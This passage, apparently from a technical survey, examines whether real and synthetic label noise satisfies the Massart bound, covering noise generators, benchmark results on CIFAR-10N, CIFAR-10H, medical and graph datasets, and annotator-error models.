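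|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 9.6% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 45.0% |
| Women | 33.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% | 46.1% |
| Immigrants | 10.3% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 44.9% |

In the original data, the odds of a high income are 2.3 times as great outside the first group as inside it. After the flips they appear to be 5.7 times as great, so membership looks like strong evidence against a high income. The flips also weaken the link between income and attributes such as education in 90% of the data. A linear rule gives education the same weight for everybody, so well-educated members of the target group also get less credit for their education.

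Even with the race column removed from the data, logistic regression missed many more African American high earners as η rose, presumably because other columns carry some of the same information. The LeakyReLU method improved without the column, and at high noise rates it missed the fewest of these earners of all the methods, though with slightly lower overall accuracy.

The planted noise satisfies the Massart bound exactly, with flip rates of 0 and η. But the theorem for FilterTron also assumes that some halfspace predicts the recorded incomes perfectly, and none does. The experiment shows that uneven noise can cause harm that overall accuracy doesn't reveal, and that a method designed for such noise can reduce that harm even where its guarantee doesn't apply.

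### How the usual generators choose flip rates

Deep learning researchers long tested networks with uniform flips, which replace a fixed share of labels with random other classes. Around 2020 they began to use instance-dependent noise instead. Most of their data sets have many classes, so learning can still be possible when the flip rate is above 1/2. If there are ten classes and a label is wrong 60% of the time, with the errors spread evenly, the correct class still gets 40% of the labels and each wrong class gets less than 7%. The errors become misleading when a wrong class is more common than the correct one, which cannot happen if the flip rate is always below 1/2.

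Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, introduced a widely copied generator. For a chosen noise rate τ, it works as follows.

1. Draw a flip rate q for each image from a normal distribution with mean τ and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the image's pixel values by random weights to get a score for each class, and exclude the correct class.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to q, give the correct class probability 1 − q, and draw the label.

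The image affects only which wrong label appears. Step 1 sets the flip rate without using the image, so a blurred photograph is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. With two classes there is only one possible wrong label, and because each image gets a single label, the result is indistinguishable from RCN at a rate of about τ. A method can therefore do well on this "instance-dependent" noise without handling the image-dependent flip rates that define the Massart model.

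The generator also doesn't cap the flip rate at 1/2. The drawn rate exceeds 1/2 for about 0.1% of images at τ = 0.2, for 16% at τ = 0.4 and for half of them at τ = 0.5. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) notes that for τ above 0.5 the correct label may no longer be the most likely one. Its version of the generator limits each wrong class to 0.9 times the probability of the correct class and spreads the excess over the other wrong classes. At a flip rate of 0.6, for example, no wrong class can exceed 0.36. The correct label therefore remains the most likely one, though the flip rate can still exceed 1/2.

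*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) caps the rates and calls the noise bounded. But the cap ρ only has to be below 1, so this noise need not be Massart noise. The cap makes it possible to pick out examples whose most likely true class is certain. Suppose class y is the true one for at most half of the cases at an input. Then at most half of the labels there can be correct labels y, and at most a share ρ of the other half can be wrong labels y, so y gets at most (1 + ρ)/2 of the labels. A class that gets more than that must be the most likely true class. With ρ = 0.3 the threshold is 65%. As ρ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 100% and the method finds almost no examples.

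Another approach replaces random draws with imperfect classifiers that act as annotators. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) lets the noisy label depend on the input, the correct label and the annotator, so that difficult images are mislabeled more often and better annotators make fewer errors. The flip rate therefore varies by image, as in the Massart model, but the procedure does not guarantee that it stays below 1/2.

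### Errors caused by damaged images

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created label errors from a known source. They damaged images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in 15 ways, such as blur, fog or low contrast, at three levels of severity. Four image classifiers then labeled each damaged image, and Islam and colleagues used the answer of one, chosen at random, as the training label.

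An image's flip rate is therefore the share of the four classifiers that get it wrong, which can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. A Massart bound keeps every flip rate below 1/2, so at most one classifier can be wrong on any image and at most 25% of all labels can be wrong. The 45 settings have between 8.3% and 75.0% wrong labels, so those above 25% must violate the bound, and the others may violate it on some images.

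Islam and colleagues compared these label distributions with CIFAR-10H, which records how people labeled CIFAR-10 photographs. They used total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. The table also gives the accuracy of networks trained on the undamaged images with the noisy labels and tested against correct labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each picks the examples it fits most easily for the other to train on. DivideMix treats hard-to-fit examples as unlabeled. The PL-IDN rows use the earlier method with imperfect annotators.

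| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Distance from human labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 0.180 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 0.133 | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 0.301 | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 0.227 | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 0.742 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
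| Low contrast, severe | 47.3% | 0.486 | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, moderate | 49.2% | 0.507 | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At similar noise rates, errors from damaged images are closer to human disagreement than errors from weak annotators are. The closest settings are all mild weather effects or mild digital damage, such as JPEG compression. The comparison is weak evidence about severe damage, because the human labels in CIFAR-10H are for undamaged photographs.

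With 10% or 20% wrong labels, the source of the errors hardly affects accuracy. Near 50%, Co-teaching's accuracy falls from 65.8% to about 44%, well below that of ordinary training. Gaussian noise raises the share of images that the classifiers label "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label show frogs. A network learns such a consistent mistake easily, so selecting the examples that are easiest to fit no longer removes the wrong labels.

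This is good evidence that the noise rate alone does not determine how a method performs. It is weaker evidence about Massart noise, because in these settings two or more classifiers must be wrong on many images. Islam and colleagues also built noisy versions of the Adult dataset with five classifiers for tabular data. Even in the mildest setting, at least 14.7% of the labels were wrong, which suggests that no simple rule predicts the recorded incomes well.

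### Medical images, planted and real errors side by side

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods for handling noisy labels on seven medical data sets. To make the planted errors realistic, they trained a network on correctly labeled images and used its predictions to choose the wrong labels. They still drew the flip rate at random, as Xia and colleagues did, without a cap.

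PathMNIST has about 90,000 training images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Ordinary training averaged 86.0% accuracy over the last five epochs with 20% planted noise, and 56.5% with 50%. Co-teaching reached 90.5% and 86.5% at the same noise levels. At 90% noise, every method scored 20% or less. For an image with a flip rate of 0.9, the correct class has a probability of 0.1 and the eight wrong classes share 0.9, so at least one wrong class is more likely than the correct one, and no method could learn the right answer from such labels alone.

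Three other data sets had errors that Ma and colleagues did not plant. In DRTiD, a set of 3,100 retinal photographs, community health workers assigned the noisy labels and experts agreed on the correct ones.

| Data set | Errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Planted, 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| DRTiD | Real | 46.4% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinal photographs) | Real | 65.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% |
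| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Real | 37.1% | 35.3% | 21.2% |

The two methods that gained 26 to 30 points on planted errors did worse than ordinary training on all three sets of real errors. Part of the reason is that Co-teaching receives the noise rate in the planted benchmark, which it would normally lack.

Besides the error patterns, another possible explanation is that the classes in the real data sets differ greatly in size. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with one dominant class, Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training (73.1% against 80.0%) even with 20% planted noise. It discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes early in training, because rare examples are hard to fit. When Ma and colleagues made PathMNIST artificially unbalanced, Co-teaching kept its lead in overall accuracy but did worse on the rare classes. A fair test of planted noise would therefore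 have to match the real data in class sizes as well as error rate.

### Errors in networks of linked items

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, planted errors in ten data sets whose items are linked, such as papers connected by citations. Three of their generators fix the total number of errors but make the chance of an error depend on the item. One favors items whose neighbors mostly belong to other classes, another favors items whose features are unusual for their class, and the third favors items whose class a trained network predicts with little certainty. None of the three caps an item's chance of being mislabeled at 1/2.

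Kim and colleagues created a fourth kind of noise by having the language model GPT-4o-mini label the items from their text and keeping its mistakes. For example, it assigned *Islam: A Concise Introduction* to "Middle East" instead of "World". Over ten repetitions, the model's errors tended to fall on the same items, while uniform flips did not. An item that the model mislabels nearly every time has a flip rate near 1, which is above any Massart bound.

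Kim and colleagues gave every generator within a data set the same noise rate, between 25% and 58%. The table shows the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a neural network that processes an item's own features separately from those of its neighbors.

| Data set | No noise | Uniform flips | Neighbor-based | Feature-based | Network doubt | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 87.0% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 70.3% |
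| History (books) | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 66.5% |

The language model's errors did more harm than uniform flips on nine of the ten data sets. The three rule-based generators gave mixed results, and did less harm than uniform flips on Cora-ML. Making errors depend on the input is therefore not enough to make learning harder. Among the input-dependent generators, accuracy was lower where the errors were concentrated in a few wrong classes, a pattern similar to that of the frog labels in CIFAR-10.

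Kim and colleagues also compared 23 methods on the language model's errors. Plain GraphSAGE had the highest average accuracy, 59.7%. The best noise-robust method that ran on all ten data sets reached 55.6%, but it builds on a different network, which reached 51.6% without the added method.

### The missing tests

None of these three benchmarks includes an algorithm with a Massart guarantee, and published tests of such algorithms seem to be rare. Papers such as *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* and that of Diakonikolas and Zarifis focus on how many examples and how much computation learning requires. The benchmarks also test deep networks that choose among many classes, whereas these algorithms learn a halfspace to separate two classes.

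A researcher could still make a direct comparison by taking two classes of CIFAR-10, representing each image by the features that a trained network computes, and flipping labels at rates that depend on the image but stay below a known bound. Varying those rates while holding the bound fixed would show whether the algorithms benefit from cleaner labels, which their theorems do not guarantee. Computing time should not be an obstacle, since in 2020 a run of FilterTron on 1,000 points took about two seconds on a laptop.

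## Measurements of real labelling errors: does the bound hold?

Artificially added label errors can be made to satisfy the Massart bound, but human annotators' errors may not satisfy it. Researchers can test whether flip rates in real labels vary with the input, whether they all stay below 1/2, and whether errors on different examples are independent. The proofs rely on the second and third properties but not the first, since equal flip rates are just random classification noise (RCN), an easier case.

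### Flip rates vary with the input

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*) collected human labels for the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and published them as CIFAR-10N. They recruited 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid 3 cents per ten images, plus a bonus for workers who labeled many. Three different workers labeled each image. Wei and colleagues blocked workers who answered in an obvious pattern, but never rejected an answer for being wrong.

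The three sets of answers have error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% against the official CIFAR-10 labels. A majority vote, with a random choice when all three differ, cuts the rate to 9.03%. At least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of the images.

That last figure shows that the errors are not spread evenly. If every image were equally hard and the workers erred independently, all three would be right with probability 0.828 × 0.819 × 0.824 = 0.558, and 44.2% of the images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share is four percentage points lower, a difference of about 2,000 images, because errors cluster on the same images. Some of the ten batches of images went to less accurate workers, but doing the calculation batch by batch still gives 43.9%.

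Differences between classes could also produce this gap. If cats are harder to label than ships, but all images within a class are equally hard, errors will be more common among cats and the noise will be class-conditional.

To separate the two explanations, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to turn the images into features, split each class into five clusters of similar images, and counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. Under class-conditional noise, the five clusters should have nearly the same counts. The clusters differed far more for the human labels than for artificial class-conditional noise with the same average rates (p = 1.8 × 10^(−36)). That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test repeats its measurement ten times on the same labels. Still, each of the ten classes except "automobile" differed individually.

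In CIFAR-100N, a relabeled version of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, each training image got its label from one worker, who first chose one of 20 groups and then a class within it. Of these labels, 40.2% of the class labels and 25.6% of the group labels are wrong. The same test found a difference within about half of the classes. Each CIFAR-100N cluster holds only about 100 images, so the test could easily have missed differences in the other half.

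*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found a tight group of similar deer images in CIFAR-10N that workers often labeled "horse". These errors were not random, because a network could learn to classify the deer as horses from neighboring images, without relying on the mislabeled image itself.

The variation also makes learning harder. Ordinary training on the first set of CIFAR-10N labels gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 91.0% on class-conditional noise with the same average rates. When Wei and colleagues used a wrong label wherever any worker had given one, accuracy was 77.7% on the human labels and 86.7% on the matching class-conditional noise. The gap almost disappeared with DivideMix, which treats hard-to-fit examples as unlabeled.

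### Some flip rates exceed one half

With more than two classes, the natural requirement is weaker than a flip rate below 1/2: at every input x, the correct class must beat each wrong class by a fixed gap,

P(label = f(x)) − P(label = j) ≥ h > 0 for every wrong class j.

With two classes, this condition is the usual 1 − 2η(x) ≥ h. A noise bound below 1/2 always implies the condition, but with more than two classes, flip rates above 1/2 can also satisfy it, as in some of the planted noise described earlier.

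Three labels per image are too few to determine whether CIFAR-10N meets either requirement. The majority was wrong on 9.03% of the images, but if every flip rate were 0.177, at least two of the three workers would be wrong on 8.3% of them by chance. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they gave the same wrong label on the remaining 0.48%, or about 240 images. This count is more informative, because it would be only about three if errors were equally likely on every image and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular wrong classes, and probably on particular images too. But three identical wrong labels don't prove that most other workers would choose the same label.

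A better test needs many more labels per image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected them for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 people labeled 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check their attention. After dropping 14 people who failed the checks, they had 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 per image, which form the data set CIFAR-10H.

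*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows several photographs whose official label is "cat". For some, all annotators chose "cat". For one, only 4% did, so its flip rate is about 0.96. The most common answer was "dog" for two of the photographs, "frog" for one and "deer" for one.

Such images are rare. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) tests ways of finding wrong majority labels in CIFAR-10H. It doesn't report how many labels are wrong, but its precision figures are consistent with 77 in 10,000, or 0.77%. At most half of the annotators gave the official label on each of these images, so, judging from 50 labels per image, the flip rate is at least 1/2 and the weaker multi-class requirement fails too. Some of the 77 may be near-ties that came out wrong by chance, but the 4% cat is not a near-tie.

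The official label could be wrong on some of them, though Goh and colleagues cite checks that found few such errors. According to Wei and colleagues, the makers of CIFAR-10 found the images by searching for the class name, and students then rejected those that didn't fit. An official "cat" label can therefore reflect information that isn't visible in 32 × 32 pixels. Class totals would not reveal where the majority vote and the official label differ. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports that majority votes put between 981 and 1,015 images in each class, against 1,000 officially.

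CIFAR-100N has only one label per image, but its class totals can still show a violation. In the classes "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the most frequent label is a wrong one. If the correct label were more probable than every wrong label for each image, we would expect it to be the most frequent label in its class. So, unless sampling error explains the totals, some images in these classes must break the multi-class requirement. Part of the cause is that the official label is only one of several reasonable answers. Wei and colleagues mention photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which workers tend to label "man".

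Flip rates are much closer to 1/2 on harder tasks. Schmarje and colleagues gathered ten image collections with several labels per image and measured how often an annotator agrees with the most common label. No other choice of correct label would agree with the annotators more often, so one minus this agreement is the lowest average flip rate consistent with the labels. Seven of the ten collections appear below.

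| Collection | Classes | Labels per image | Agreement with the most common label (mean ± standard deviation) | Lowest possible average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10 | 51 | 95.4% ± 8.9 | 4.6% |
| Plankton | 10 | 24 | 93.3% ± 13.6 | 6.7% |
| Turkey | 3 | 15 | 91.6% ± 13.8 | 8.4% |
| Mice Bone | 3 | 15 | 85.1% ± 17.5 | 14.9% |
| Quality MRI | 2 | 100 | 71.6% ± 12.3 | 28.4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 6 | 35 | 66.5% ± 19.5 | 33.5% |
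| Pig | 4 | 7 | 65.3% ± 19.5 | 34.7% |

The standard deviations are further evidence that the flip rate varies between images. If every CIFAR-10H image had the same flip rate, random variation among 51 votes would give a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, but the observed one is 8.9.

In the last two collections, an image one standard deviation below the mean has less than 50% agreement, so its flip rate is above 1/2 even if the most common label is correct. The MRI collection has two classes, like the theory, so the majority label always gets at least half the votes. But on an image one standard deviation below the mean, it gets only 59%. A noise bound for this collection would have to be so close to 1/2 that the gap h is nearly zero, and guarantees that divide by h would be weak.

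The flip rate also depends on how the labels were collected, so a noise bound measured in one labeling project is weak evidence about another. Wei and colleagues found that a single label is wrong about 5% of the time in CIFAR-10H and 18% of the time in CIFAR-10N, although both projects used the same kind of photographs and people spent a little under five seconds on each. Peterson and colleagues, who collected the CIFAR-10H labels, paid a base rate per image more than twice that of CIFAR-10N. They asked people to be both quick and accurate but set no time limit, while the CIFAR-10N tasks expired after two minutes.

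### Errors on different examples are not independent

CIFAR-10N allows a simple test of the third claim. Wei and colleagues randomly divided the images into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should be equally hard. If errors were independent, the batch error rates would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. In the first set of labels, they range from 13.4% to 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

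The variance is about 36 times what independent errors would produce, so a batch of 5,000 labels estimates the overall flip rate about as precisely as 140 independent labels would. Wei and colleagues suspect that more people submitted careless answers in the worst batch. A few people can have that much influence because the work was divided so unevenly. Workers labeled 201 images on average, with a standard deviation of 329, so the average label came from someone who labeled about 740 images.

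In nine of the ten batches, fewer images have at least one wrong label than independent errors would give, as expected when errors concentrate on hard images. In the worst batch, slightly more do, 59.4% instead of 58.0%. This is probably because nobody could label the same image twice, so one careless worker's errors had to fall on different images.

Dependence of this kind does not raise any flip rate above 1/2, though it does make sample-size bounds too optimistic for a given number of labels, because they assume independent examples. The algorithms of Chen and colleagues tolerate errors coordinated by an adversary, but only among labels selected by independent coin tosses. A careless worker who receives ten images at a time nearly fits this model.

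Dependence does more harm when one person labels everything, because that person's habits then apply to whole regions of the input space. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, cite an experiment by Reidsma and op den Akker in which a classifier learned the biases of the annotator who labeled its training data and did worse when tested on another annotator's labels.

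### Easy cases and hard cases

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov proposed a simple model of such labels. Each item is either easy or hard. All annotators agree on the easy items, and each annotator labels the hard ones by tossing a coin, which may differ between annotators to reflect their biases. With fair coins, the hard items have a flip rate of exactly 1/2, like the coin-toss labels discussed earlier. The useful question is how many *easy* items a learner gets wrong because its training data included hard ones.

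Hard items cause ERM to misclassify only a small share of the easy items, and that share shrinks with more data. In the worst case, the hard items lie in a band parallel to the true hyperplane, with a thin strip of easy items between the band and the hyperplane. If the hard items are labelled by coin toss and make up a fixed share of N examples, one label will outnumber the other among them by order sqrt(N). If that surplus favors the wrong side, ERM moves its hyperplane to the far side of the band and misclassifies the strip, which can contain about sqrt(N) easy items. With 10,000 examples, 15% of them hard, ERM may misclassify about 1% of the easy items this way.

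The voted perceptron, a method then common in language processing, can do worse. It runs the ordinary Perceptron once through the data, stores every hyperplane produced along the way, and classifies new inputs by a vote among them. The harmful arrangement here places the hard items far out on the positive side, and half of them are labelled −1. When the Perceptron processes one of these mislabelled items, it makes a large correction because the item lies far from the hyperplane. This moves the threshold outwards, past many easy positive items.

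The proof uses a simplified version in which only the threshold moves, and a mistake moves it into the zone where the misclassified item lies. Let γ be the share of hard items, and consider a strip of easy positive items next to the true hyperplane. At each step the threshold leaves this strip with probability γ/2, when a hard item labeled −1 arrives. It returns only when an item from the strip itself arrives. If the strip holds less than γ/2 of the inputs, the threshold spends most of its time beyond it, and the vote misclassifies the whole strip. With 15% hard items this can be almost 7.5% of all inputs, however large the sample. (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov use a strip of exactly γ/2 and state that the threshold is beyond it two thirds of the time. The Markov chain they write down gives only one half, but a slightly narrower strip repairs the argument.)

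The two results differ because ERM counts each hard item once, while the Perceptron gives distant items more influence. Weighting by distance also made the LeakyReLU loss fail under Massart noise.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error. In their model, the log-odds that an annotator is wrong depend on the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and circumstances such as fatigue. They fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

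When the consensus label counts as correct, the fitted model gives an average annotator an error rate of about 18% on an average item. Item difficulty is the largest source of variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for the two rounds. The error rate rises to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation worse than average. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about 2% of the items have flip rates above 1/2. That figure depends on the assumption, since a normal distribution always puts some probability above 1/2.

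Ambiguity has the largest effect on labelling errors. In the model, about 35% of ambiguous items and 6% of other items have wrong labels, which is about a ninefold difference in odds. This estimate is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels. After they accounted for ambiguity, no measure of the text itself, such as sentence length or shared words, predicted errors.

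Under another measure, they counted a label as an error if its annotator later rejected it. The odds of error were then about a third *lower* for ambiguous items. Annotators disagreed with each other on these items but stood by their own labels. For such items there may be no target function f, and so no flip rate.

Chew and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators share one truth by looking at who accepts whose labels. A single correct label is plausible if some items confuse everybody and annotators otherwise behave alike. But if some pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's labels more often than item difficulty and personal habits can explain, the data contain several consistent readings, and a learner trained on the majority label learns the reading of the largest group.

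### Labels written by a model

A language model that always gives the same answer to an input has a flip rate of 0 or 1 on that input. If it mislabels any inputs, its flip rate on them is 1, so no Massart bound below 1/2 holds, however accurate the model is on average. A model that mislabels 2% of inputs therefore produces adversarial label noise with a rate of 2%, not Massart noise with a bound of 0.02, even though its average flip rate is 0.02.

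Sampling the model's answers at random doesn't necessarily help, because the errors may recur on the same items, as GPT-4o-mini's did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Repeated queries to one model therefore measure how consistent it is, not how often it is right.

A user could instead ask several different models and pick one answer at random. This keeps the flip rate below 1/2 only if fewer than half of them are wrong on any given input, and models trained on similar data may well be wrong on the same inputs.

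Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with human annotators. On CIFAR-10H, the classifiers agreed unanimously on 83.5% of the images and the annotators on only 35.7%. Much of that gap arises because each image had eight classifier votes but about 50 human votes. Given the average agreement in the table above, eight randomly chosen people would be unanimous on at least 69% of the images.

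Their second data set, FER+, gives a fairer comparison, because at most ten people labeled the facial expression in each picture. The classifiers were unanimous on 56.3% of the test images and the people on 28.0%. On a third of the images, the classifiers were unanimous while people were divided. These classifiers were not language models, and they had all learned from the same majority votes, but a user who takes agreement among models as a sign of a low flip rate also risks missing human disagreement. The classifiers' confidence was also only a weak to moderate guide to human disagreement, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55.

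### What repeated labels can establish

For an input with a trusted answer and several independent labels, the table gives the highest flip rate consistent with those labels at 95% confidence.

| Labels for the input | If none is wrong | If one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 51 | 6% | 9% |

An input that gets three correct labels out of three could still have a flip rate above 1/2. Five out of five nearly rules this out, because an input with a flip rate of 1/2 gets five correct labels only 3% of the time. But if 1,000 inputs in a data set of 10,000 had flip rates of 1/2, about 30 of them would still get five correct labels.

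Repeated labels are more useful for studying the whole data set than any one input. With two labels per input, the share of inputs on which both are wrong estimates the average of η(x)². Subtracting the square of the average flip rate gives the variance of the flip rates. The published error rates for CIFAR-10N imply that both labels in a pair are wrong between 4.4% and 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all images had the same flip rate. The flip rates therefore have a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.15 around their mean of 0.177, if workers err independently on a given image.

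A third label per input adds the average of η(x)³, and so on. But a few such averages cannot rule out a small group of inputs with flip rates above 1/2, which the Massart bound forbids.

With two classes and independent labels, majority voting lowers the flip rate where the bound holds and raises it where the flip rate exceeds 1/2. With five labels, a flip rate of 0.2 becomes 0.058, but a flip rate of 0.6 becomes 0.68. Goh and colleagues' figures imply that 2.4% of the majority labels were wrong when they kept one to five labels per CIFAR-10H image, from randomly chosen annotators. With all 50 or so labels per image, 0.77% were still wrong, and more labels of the same kind would not fix most of these errors.

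Whether a learner should use the majority label or every label separately depends on how well we understand the noise. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares the two for logistic regression with m labels per input. If flip rates follow the logistic curve, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/m with separate labels but only as 1/sqrt(m) with majority voting. After a vote, almost all labels farther than about 1/sqrt(m) from the hyperplane are correct, and only uncertain labels are informative about its exact direction. If flip rates follow some other curve, voting does better for large m, because its variance keeps falling at the slower rate while the variance from separate labels levels off.

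Statistical models of annotators are meant to improve on voting, but they assume in advance how errors depend on the input, which is what we want to measure. The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, gives each annotator a table of probabilities for confusing one class with another. The table is the same for all inputs of a class, so each annotator's noise is class-conditional. GLAD, from 2009, adds the difficulty of the input. An annotator with skill α is right about an input with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where β > 0 is small for hard inputs. This probability approaches 1/2 as inputs get harder, but for an annotator with positive skill it never falls below 1/2. GLAD therefore cannot represent a cat that 96% of competent people take for something else, and fitting it cannot show whether such inputs exist.

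Another use of repeated labels is to keep only the inputs on which everyone agrees. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman used the model of easy and hard cases to calculate how many hard items would remain. If two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 100, up to 13.8% of the 900 agreed items may be hard ones that both labelled at random and matched by chance, with 95% confidence. To get this below 5%, they could disagree on at most 33. If five annotators all agree on 660 of the 1,000 items, at most 5% of those are chance agreements, even though the overall agreement looks poor by the usual standards. The calculation counts only chance agreement, because the model assumes that nobody errs on an easy item, so it would not detect a mistake that all annotators share.

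Collecting more labels cannot reveal such a mistake. Suppose 90% of the labels for an input with two possible classes are +1. The flip rate is 0.1 if the correct label is +1 and 0.9 if it is −1, and the labels look the same in both cases. Repeated labels show how far the flip rate is from 1/2, but not whether it is above or below 1/2.

Trusted labels for some inputs can show whether the majority label is wrong on those inputs and limit how common such errors are elsewhere. If experts check 300 random inputs and find that the majority was right every time, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on less than 1% of the data. The Massart bound requires it to be right on every input. In CIFAR-10H, a random audit of 300 images would miss all 77 images with a wrong majority label about 10% of the time. Checking the images with the least agreement is more efficient. By Goh and colleagues' figures,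 the 500 images with the least agreement include 69 of the 77. The other eight are scattered among 9,500 images on which annotators mostly agree, and ranking by agreement does not help to find them.

The reference label is often a majority vote. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) notes that this is true of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with five labels each. With two classes, the voters' flip rate measured against their own majority can never exceed 1/2, so a test of the bound on such data would always succeed. A meaningful test needs an independent reference, such as a tissue sample used to check the reading of a scan. For the emotion on a face in FER+, it is hard to say what an independent reference would be.
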